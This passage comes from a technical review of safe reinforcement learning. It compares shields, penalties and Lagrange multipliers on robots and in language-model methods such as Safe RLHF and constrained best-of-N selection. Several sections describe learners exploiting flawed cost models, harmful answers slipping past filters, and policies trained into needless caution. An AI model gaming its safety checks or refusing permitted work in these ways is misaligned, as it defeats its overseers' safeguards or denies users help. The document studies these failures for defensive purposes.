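Limiting the cost of exploration cut unsafe events during training by about half or more compared with exploring without a limit. Wu and colleagues' method had even fewer in all three scenarios, but almost twice as many collisions as COX-Q in the tests.

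With a single run per method, small differences could be due to chance. The researchers had also switched off the fourth adjustment, because the cost limit was so close to zero that the program would have stopped exploring with it on. The counts leave out the first 5,120 steps, but COX-Q still had more than 1,000 unsafe events in every scenario, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not for a car on a real road.

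### Starting from a policy that is already safe

An agent can avoid violations early in training if it starts with a cautious policy that already meets the limit. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) builds its method, SOOPER, around such a policy, which it calls a prior. The prior can come from a simulator or recorded data, and it doesn't have to be good at the task.

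The learner proposes an action at each step. The prior takes over if

cost so far + predicted future cost ≥ d

The prediction covers the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy, plus an allowance for uncertainty. The full rule also discounts later costs. Suppose the limit is 25, the run has already accumulated a cost of 15, and the predicted future cost is 6. If uncertainty adds 5, the total is 26 and the agent follows the prior policy instead. Once the agent has more data and uncertainty adds only 2, the total is 23 and it can take the proposed action. The agent can therefore take more of its proposed actions as its model improves.

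This is a recovery policy that enforces a limit on expected cost. The learner practises in a learned simulation, where a run ends whenever the prior would take over. The learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have gone on to earn, so it gains by avoiding a takeover only if it can earn more than the prior within the limit.

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes that the prior is safe under every model of the environment consistent with the initial knowledge, that the program's uncertainty estimates are reliable, and that the environment changes smoothly with the agent's actions.

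In tests on five simulated tasks with five seeds, SOOPER was the only method that met the limit throughout training on every task. All the methods, including a standard multiplier, started from the same priors, which were trained under slightly different physics. SOOPER also stayed within the limit when random noise of up to an eighth of the full range was added to each action, although the proof assumes a different kind of noise.

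The team also trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive past three tyres to a goal. Over five runs, SOOPER earned about twice as much reward as the prior and met the limit throughout. The limit applies to a cost that grows with the energy of a collision, so the car could have touched a tyre and still met it.

On one navigation task, the team compared the prior with a simpler fallback, a hand-written policy that brakes the robot. Braking also kept the safety cost within the limit, but the agent learned more slowly because a stopped robot collects little useful experience.

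SOOPER's record, like Recovery RL's, depends on work done before the count begins. The race car's first prior came from a simulator, where crashes do no damage. For a second prior, the team recorded 25,000 steps on the real car, roughly ten minutes of driving, while the simulator-trained policy controlled it. One of the simulated tasks used 2 million recorded steps. Without a good simulator or recordings like these, someone has to collect the data first, and any accidents during collection should count toward the total.

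## What is gained by combining the methods?

A shield can prevent violations from the first step of training, but the policy may still propose dangerous actions. A penalty or constraint changes the policy, but takes time to work. Designers combine a shield with one of these to protect the learner early on and still end up with a safer policy. The combination protects much less against the safety model's mistakes, because both parts usually rely on the same model.

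Suppose the delivery robot has learned that the short route returns 10. A mask with a threshold of 0.05 blocks that route. A multiplier, λ, also penalizes the robot for the safety score of whatever route it proposes, with a limit of 0.05. At a step size of 1, λ rises by 0.25 per update and passes 13.3 after 54 updates. By then, an unmasked robot making 100 trips per update would have had about 1,620 accidents, while the masked robot has had none. After that, the robot proposes the long route in five updates out of six. If the mask later failed, the accident rate would average 5% rather than 30%.

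This works only if the multiplier is based on the score of the proposed route. The mask keeps the executed route's score at 0, so a multiplier based on that score would never rise, and the robot would keep proposing the short route.

### A mask and a multiplier on one critic

Srinivasan and colleagues built this combination in 2020 and called it safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL). Training has two phases. The first takes place where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator or on a slow robot with a person present:

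1. The agent practises an easier task behind a mask that uses the current critic's scores. It favours actions that score just below the threshold ε, because these show the critic where the boundary lies.
2. The critic learns from the latest episodes, and the policy learns from all of them.
3. The designers tune ε and the critic's discount, since tuning them on the real task would cause real failures.

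The second phase is the real task:

4. At each step the program draws several actions from the policy, discards those that score above ε and picks one of the rest. If none pass, it takes the one with the lowest score.
5. The policy trains to increase r + λ(ε − Q(s,a′)), plus an entropy bonus. Here Q is the critic's score and a′ is an action from the policy without the mask. The multiplier λ rises when the average score is above ε.

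In simulated tests, the agent in the lava-bridge task failed in about 1% of cases while learning. A four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second, then had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, and a learner with the same practice but no critic fell about three times as often. In the hardest task, a robot hand practised quarter turns of a cube, then had to turn it 50% further. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method tested, but the learner without a critic did the task better. Srinivasan and colleagues describe SQRL's policy on this task as overly cautious.

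One of the other methods started from the same pretrained policy and subtracted the critic's score, weighted by a multiplier, without masking any actions. It dropped the cube more often, which suggests that the mask helped. Srinivasan and colleagues don't report results for the mask alone, so the multiplier's contribution is unknown. Recovery RL was tested against the same combination of a multiplier and a mask, and had a better ratio of successes to violations.

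### Four assumptions behind the guarantee

Srinivasan and colleagues proved that every policy in the second phase keeps its discounted probability of failure below ε. The proof depends on four assumptions that they did not make for the experiments, and each can fail in practice.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The critic's scores are exact. | The critic is a neural network. It also learns from next actions drawn without the mask, although its scores should describe the masked policy. |
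| An action leads straight to failure with a probability above ε, or never. | Near the lava, random noise can produce any probability, including one just below ε. |
| The first phase covers every state and action in the second. | A robot that has practised only at 0.3 metres per second has little data on walking at 0.4. |
| Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state. | A robot that is already falling counts as safe until it lands. |

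The coverage assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because the second phase is meant to teach the agent something new. In one test, Srinivasan and colleagues also raised the friction under the robot's feet by 25%. The same actions then had different effects, so even scores for familiar states could be wrong.

The program also needs its fallback when no action passes. In the experiments, the fallback actions typically steadied the robot but left it little chance to earn more reward in that episode. This may explain some of the caution.

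### When the policy and the shield fight for control

A policy that doesn't learn from the shield's interventions can keep steering towards the same hazard. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a robot whose best route crosses a danger zone. The policy drives forward, the shield brakes, and the policy drives forward again. They suspect this is why returns varied widely when they used the shield alone.

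The shield uses a world model, a network that learns to predict what the robot will see and whether it will be safe. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 possible futures, each 30 steps long. If fewer than 99% of them are safe, a backup policy takes over. The target is 90% safety, and the extra nine percentage points allow for errors in the estimate. By the paper's formulas, 99% confidence that the error stays within that margin requires about 330 simulations with a perfect world model and about 1,310 with a learned one. Because this world model is learned, 512 simulations are too few for the guarantee to apply at that confidence.

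To stop this conflict, Goodall and Belardinelli added a penalty to the policy's training. The simplest version subtracts the predicted future cost from the return. The table compares it with a method that uses the same kind of world model and a self-adjusting multiplier, but no shield. Each figure averages five runs of 1 million frames, or 1.5 million for the task with vases.

| Task | Return, shield and penalty | Violations | Return, multiplier | Violations |
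|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, hazards | 17.3 | 9,354 | 19.2 | 24,996 |
| Simple robot, hazards and vases | 10.6 | 29,720 | 15.8 | 52,157 |
| Car, hazards | 8.9 | 11,423 | 11.2 | 28,639 |

Combining the methods cut violations by 43% to 63% but made the agent learn the tasks more slowly. Thousands of violations remained, partly because the world model and the backup policy were still learning.

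Two other versions also reduce the reward for dangerous behaviour, so that a large reward is less likely to outweigh the penalty. One reduces it for actions that make it harder for the backup policy to keep the robot safe, and the other for simulated runs that contain a violation. At first, they did no better than the simple penalty. But in runs of 10 million frames on the easiest task, the simple penalty's return fell to 16.6, while theirs reached 19.5 and 18.7, close to the multiplier's 19.7.

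### A learned certificate for a robot arm

Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, combined a multiplier with a projection shield. Their safety model is a Lyapunov function V, a learned measure of how far the arm is from where it should be. The arm counts as stable if V shrinks fast enough:

V̇ + αV ≤ 0

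V̇ is the rate of change of V, and α sets how fast V must change. The multiplier penalises the policy when the average breach of this condition is too large. The shield changes each motor command by the smallest amount that satisfies the condition, during both training and deployment.

The published code computes the multiplier's cost from the command after projection. The multiplier therefore responds only to breaches that the projection fails to fix, and does little to train the policy to propose better commands. The delivery robot's multiplier would have the same problem if it used executed routes.

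Cirrincione and Fagiolini tested the parts by switching them off in one trained system. With a 0.4 kg load and normal friction, the standard controller had a tracking error of 0.417 radians. Adding the learned policy without a shield reduced the error to 0.397, and adding a shield with a hand-derived V did not change it. Replacing that V with the learned one reduced the error to 0.247. These figures measure accuracy rather than violations. The researchers also never removed the multiplier from training, so the test can't show what it added.

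The shield also caused failures. With no load, the error rose to 22.1 radians, compared with 0.5 for the standard controller. The projection formula divides by a measure of how strongly the motors can affect V, so when that measure is close to zero, a tiny error produces a huge command.

On a larger arm, the shield was active about 70% of the time when an old V was reused for a new reward, compared with 36% when training started fresh. The old V had adapted to the old policy, so the shield counteracted any departure from that policy. Cirrincione and Fagiolini advise retraining V whenever the task changes. SQRL instead carries its critic over to a new task, and its cautious behavior with the cube may have a similar cause.

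### Penalties for triggering the shield

Another way to combine the methods, proposed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), is to penalise the learner whenever the shield intervenes. The learner then learns to avoid an unsafe action without ever carrying it out. If it instead receives the normal reward for the replacement action, nothing trains it to stop proposing the unsafe one, so the shield must stay on. With projection, the penalty also helps correct the aliasing described earlier.

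The size of the penalty matters a great deal. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight while a shield corrected its actions using a known model of the drone's motion. They subtracted the squared size of each correction, multiplied by a weight, from the reward. The highest possible return was 250.

| Penalty weight | Return with the shield on | Return with the shield off |
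|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With small penalty weights, the drone could hardly fly without the shield. With weights of 10 or more, it flew as well on average without the shield as with it. It still broke its safety limits without the shield, but less often as the penalty increased. The return doesn't include these violations, so a good return without the shield doesn't show that the drone is safe.

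A fixed penalty helped less in the snake game from *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. An agent trained with a shield won 698 of 1,000 games when tested without one. A penalty of 100 for each blocked action raised this to 776, well below the 870 wins of an agent trained without a shield. When tested with the shield, every agent won between 906 and 925 games.

Penalising interventions can also make the learner avoid places where the shield would have kept it safe. Suppose a delivery robot earns 8 points by taking a narrow lane, where the shield prevents accidents by correcting its steering three times per trip. If each correction carries a 1-point penalty, the lane is worth 5 points, so the robot takes a longer route worth 6. It gives up 2 points of return and is no safer, as long as the shield stays on.

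The drone experiment hints at this. The figure of eight extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so the best safe flight ran along the edge. At a weight of 100, the drone may have kept its distance from the edge, which would explain the drop in return. But Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues didn't measure that distance, and the drop of 12 points is smaller than the spread of about 14 in each result.

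### One safety model attached twice

Combining two methods doesn't protect against errors in a safety model they share. The alley from the earlier example has an accident risk of 40% but a safety score of 0, so neither the mask nor the penalty keeps the robot out, and it has as many accidents as with either method alone. SQRL has this weakness because its mask and multiplier use the same critic. So does the method of Goodall and Belardinelli, whose shield and penalties use costs predicted by the same world model.

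Adding a penalty can even undo the benefit of a shield. In the earlier example where the alley returned only 5, the shield alone kept the robot on the long route. With the penalty of λ = 30 added, the robot switches to the alley, and its accident rate rises from 0 to 40%.

The combination works better when the safety model makes random errors. When the model scored the alley correctly on only half of all trips, the accident rate with the shield alone was 20%. If a penalty of 20 is added, the robot learns to take the long route, and the shield stops half of its attempts to enter the alley while it is learning.

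### A second model, or a second kind of data

A second safety model helps only if it catches dangers that the first misses. Suppose two models each miss 10% of unsafe actions, and their errors are independent. If either model can block an action, 1% of unsafe actions get through. If an action is blocked only when both models flag it, 19% do. But if each model also wrongly blocks 5% of safe actions, letting either one block raises the false alarm rate to almost 10%.

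Goodall and Belardinelli's shield uses two critics to estimate the cost beyond the end of each simulation. It takes the lower of the two estimates, so a high estimate from one critic has no effect unless the other's is also high.

Two models often miss the same things. If both receive camera images through an encoder that leaves out the block in the maze, neither can detect it. Separate training alone didn't prevent shared errors among the critics in the MICE experiments or the judges that Wong and colleagues tested. A second model is therefore likely to add more if its sensors, labels or training data differ as well as its starting point.

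Observed accidents provide information that doesn't depend on the safety model. Suppose the shield uses the model's scores, but each real accident incurs a penalty of 20. The alley that returns 9 is then worth 9 − 20 × 0.40 = 1 on average. If the robot's estimate starts at 9 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new result, it falls below 6 after about five trips, with two accidents on average. The robot then takes the long route. The shield already blocks the short route, so the robot doesn't need accidents there to learn to avoid it. The company can also add the two accidents to the safety model's training data, so the shield might block the alley if the learner later forgets them.

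## Do the same trade-offs appear in language models?

Most of the same trade-offs appear in language models, though the evidence is thinner. The multipliers in constrained optimization still oscillate, fixed penalty weights still need tuning, and learners still find answers that the safety model wrongly classifies as safe. The biggest difference is that using a shield to prevent violations from the first training step matters less than it does for a robot, because a harmful answer during training usually reaches nobody.

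### From robots to text

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is either the next token or the whole answer. The learned safety model, usually called a cost model, learns from people's judgements of which answers are harmful.

The cost model normally gives the finished answer one score, which the learner receives at the last token. This avoids the double counting on the ramp, where a safety critic penalized the same fall at every step. Shielding is also easier, because a filter can check the whole answer before the user sees it, whereas a robot's shield has to predict what an action will do.

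A model that can run commands or send messages during training could still do real harm. The models in the experiments below only write answers, and the researchers judge safety by the answers each model writes after training.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, after the reward model has learned from people's preferences. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, added a cost model and a limit:

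1. People label each answer as safe or unsafe, checking 14 kinds of harm. They then rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model learns the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns the harmlessness rankings and the labels, so that harmful answers score above 0 and harmless ones below.
3. The language model trains for a high reward score under a limit on the average cost score, with a self-adjusting multiplier λ.

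Annotators agreed with each other more often when they ranked helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

The multiplier follows the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (average cost score − limit)

where α is a step size. If α is 0.04, λ is 1 and the average is 2 above the limit, λ rises to about 1.08. The logarithm keeps λ above zero, and a large λ moves faster than a small one.

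Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the harmfulness of every answer, but they limited the average instead because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe. A model can therefore stay within the limit while giving a few very harmful answers among many harmless ones, just as the delivery robot can while occasionally taking the short route.

The cost model's score is also used to update both the policy and λ. In the delivery example, that setup gave a reported accident rate of 3% when the true rate was 9%. Dai and colleagues used two partial safeguards. In the second and third rounds of training, they set the limit at −3, well below the boundary between safe and unsafe. They also retrained the cost model each round on answers from the latest language model, including answers to prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

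"Safe RLHF" started with Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Human evaluators judged its answers harmful on 53.08% of the test prompts. After three rounds of fine-tuning, that rate fell to 2.45%, and evaluators also found the answers more helpful. These gains can't all be attributed to the Lagrange multiplier, because the prompts, the cost model and the cost limit also changed between rounds.

Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by comparing it with fixed weights. They subtracted ν times the cost score from the reward, using seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 judge the results. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the multiplier did.

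Part of the reason may be that a harmless answer has a negative cost score, which a fixed weight turns into a bonus. At ν = 5, an answer that scores −4 gets 15 points more than one that scores −1, although both are harmless. The model can keep increasing its reward by becoming more cautious than necessary. A self-adjusting λ shrinks once the average cost score is within the limit, which also shrinks the bonus.

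### A fixed penalty that switches off

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, kept the limit d but replaced the multiplier with a fixed λ. Training maximises

average reward − λ · max(average cost score − d, 0)

so the penalty applies only when the average is above the limit.

This also solves a problem that an ordinary fixed penalty has with the delivery robot. If the robot takes the short route on a fraction p of trips, its objective at λ = 20 and d = 0.03 is

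6 + 4p − 20 · max(0.30p − 0.03, 0)

The objective rises until p reaches 0.10 and then falls, so the robot takes the short route on 10% of trips and earns 6.4. Any λ above 13.3 gives the same plan. With an ordinary penalty of 20, the robot never takes the short route.

Pandit and colleagues object to the multiplier because its guarantees hold only on average over many training updates, and nobody can average the successive versions of a large language model into one. They also argue that the multiplier makes training unstable. The new penalty switches fully on or off with each batch of answers, so it doesn't lag behind the policy as a multiplier does.

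Their theorem states that the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative average reward. If rewards can fall to −R, λ must be twice as large for the same argument to hold. The guarantee can also be loose. With the main experiments' λ of 20 and rewards between 0 and 10, it allows an excess of 0.5, half the range of their cost score. Like the multiplier, the penalty limits only the average cost across answers, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge.

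### A different cost model

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model. They argue that learning from rankings forces the model to score one of two harmless answers as more harmful, and that over many comparisons this can lead it to classify a harmless answer as unsafe. Their model learns only from safe and unsafe labels.

A newer model was trained on the same data as the Safe RLHF cost model, and both were tested on 1,000 answers. The older model wrongly flagged 422 of the 466 safe answers, while the newer one flagged 22. But the older model caught all 534 unsafe answers, while the newer one missed 8, and a learner can exploit such misses.

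Two of Dai and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They reported that their cost models distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones with 85% to 96% accuracy, whereas the older model's accuracy was 58% by Pandit and colleagues' counts. They also found that using a plain safety classifier as the cost signal reduced harm much less than their combined model did. The classifiers and test data differed, so the dispute over rankings is unresolved.

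Pandit and colleagues trained a language model with each combination of the two changes to separate their effects. People then judged the models' answers to 200 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's safety training.

| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty with limit | 67.5% | 62.5% |
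| New | Multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed penalty with limit | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Changing the training method raised the share of safe answers by 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and 20.5 with the new one. An external safety classifier ranked the four combinations of training method and cost model in the same order.

This is good evidence that the new penalty can beat that particular multiplier, but it leaves several questions open:

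- **Tuning.** The new cost model scores answers from 0 to 1, while the old one's scores range over several units. Smaller excesses move λ more slowly, so the multiplier needs a new step size to compete fairly.
- **Other methods.** The four combinations don't include an ordinary fixed penalty or a multiplier with damping.
- **Stability.** The comparison judges finished models, so it doesn't test whether the new penalty makes training steadier. Each combination also had only one trained model, which says nothing about variation between runs.

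The fixed weight λ needs tuning too. At λ = 30, every answer in one test scored as safe, but many became much less helpful. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts stayed unsafe.

The learner showed no clear sign of having exploited the new cost model. On 1,000 prompts, the language model trained against this cost model gave 56 answers that it passed but people found harmful, compared with 72 for the Safe RLHF model. A longer or harder training run might give a different result.

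### Multipliers with a ceiling

Models that take images as well as text give more direct evidence on stability. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the plain multiplier update could make such a model collapse, so they capped λ. During training, λ rose quickly to the cap and stayed there while harmful answers became rarer. It then fluctuated with the reward and the cost before falling to zero.

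They also compared this method with fixed weights on one model. The fixed weights worked well only in a narrow range, and extreme values produced gibberish. With the adjusting multiplier, λ, the answers beat the original model's about 70% of the time on both helpfulness and safety, whatever λ's starting value. A ceiling on λ can leave the model outside its limit, because λ can't rise further if the penalty at the ceiling is too weak.

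### Choosing among answers at run time

The closest counterpart to a shield leaves the language model alone and selects from its answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply the Safe RLHF limit in this way:

1. The model writes 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts, and separate models score each answer for reward r and cost c.
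2. For a trial value of λ, the program gives more weight to answers with a high r − λc and calculates the weighted average cost.
3. Raising λ can only lower this average or leave it unchanged, so a simple search finds the λ that meets the limit.
4. The program repeats the search on 10,000 resampled versions of the data and picks a λ near the top of the results, as a safety margin. This takes about two minutes.
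5. In use, the model writes 20 answers to each prompt, and the program returns the one with the highest r − λc.

The search doesn't oscillate, because the model's answers stay the same while λ changes. But a frozen model can become only as safe as the answers it already writes, as tests with Llama-3.2-3B show:

| Limit on average cost score | λ | Average cost score of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
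| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | limit out of reach |

Near the end of the range, a slightly stricter limit requires a far larger λ. At −5, no weight is enough.

In the main comparison, with λ at about 0.6, this method balanced helpfulness and safety better than the other run-time methods. Raising λ to 2 made the answers less helpful and only slightly safer. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, had the best balance overall.

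The size of the measured safety gain depends on which model scores the answers. Scores from separate reward and cost models showed a clear effect of λ. When GPT-4o-mini rated the answers, helpfulness and harmlessness hardly changed between λ = 0 and λ = 2. Chittepu and colleagues think that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities into one, because its ratings for them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. The selection may also have improved the cost score more than the answers themselves. Human ratings would help distinguish these explanations.

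Pandit and colleagues tested a similar method with ten answers per prompt and their own penalty. An expert judged 76 of 80 chosen answers safe for their model (95%) and 49 of 80 for Safe RLHF (61%). In another of their tests, single answers from the same two models were safe 93.6% and 64.0% of the time. The prompts differed, but these figures are little evidence that choosing among ten answers helped.

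Run-time selection also takes more computation for every prompt. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) points out that writing two answers doubles the computation for generation, although a server can write them in parallel to keep the delay small. Twenty answers take about 20 times as much computation as one, plus the scoring. Pandit and colleagues' training run took about 235 GPU-hours. If one answer takes a GPU-second, the 19 extra answers per prompt use that much after about 45,000 prompts. Selection therefore adds little computation for a trial or a rarely used system, but a lot for a popular one.

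### More answers, more chances to miss

Selection can exploit a safety model without any training. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied programs that discard answers the safety model flags and return the remaining one with the highest reward. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful but pass the filter, and the reward model scores them above every safe answer. The program returns a harmful one whenever it has at least one to choose from:

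| Answers per prompt | Chance of returning a harmful one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

A reward model for helpfulness could easily score a harmful answer above a safe one, because a full reply to a dangerous request looks more helpful than a refusal. In experiments with language models, Wachi and colleagues found that a harmful answer became more likely to outrank every safe one as the number of answers grew.

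The delivery robot's shield failed in the same way when it allowed the alley and the robot chose it for its high return. Wachi and colleagues propose favouring high rewards less strongly. If the program picks at random from the higher-reward half of the answers that pass the filter, it is at most twice as likely to return a harmful one as if it picked at random from all of them, however many answers it generates. Even a completely random choice would sometimes return a harmful answer that the filter missed.

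Other systems generate a new answer each time the filter flags one. Ji and colleagues did this for up to five rounds and raised safety by an average of 40.9%. In tests, their filter caught 87% of harmful content and wrongly flagged 20% of harmless content. If every answer to a prompt were harmful and the filter's errors were independent, such a filter would let one through within five answers about half the time. Refusing after the first flag would keep the risk at 13%. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) analyses the same effect for answer quality and proposes thresholds that adapt as the system generates more answers.

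### What carries over from control tasks

Sensitivity to fixed weights carries over to language models most clearly, since both Safe RLHF and its image version found it. The swings in λ also carry over, although the evidence comes mainly from the image version. Language models also learn to exploit a safety model during training, as the coding experiments described earlier showed. Dropping flagged answers instead of penalising them only partly prevents this.

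The advantage of looking ahead also seems to carry over to language models. Some run-time methods steer each token, so they have to score unfinished answers. Chittepu and colleagues tested three such methods. The best one learned to predict the final score from the text so far, much as a safety critic predicts a future violation. The other two did poorly. One used a model trained on complete answers, and the other relied on the assumption that the start of a good answer is itself good. All three still produced less helpful answers than the unsteered model, according to the separate reward model.

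Three findings from control tasks remain untested in these experiments:

- **Dependence on the shield.** Robots trained behind a shield often did badly without it. None of these experiments trains a language model behind a filter and then removes the filter.
- **Correcting λ with real violations.** In control tasks, observed accidents could make up for a cost model whose scores were uniformly too low. Safe RLHF adjusts λ from the cost model's scores. People could label a sample of answers in each round and λ could follow their labels, at the price of more annotation.
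- **Violations during training.** These experiments don't count harmful answers during training, so they can't show whether shields have the same early advantage as in robotics. That count would matter for a language model that acts on real systems while it learns.
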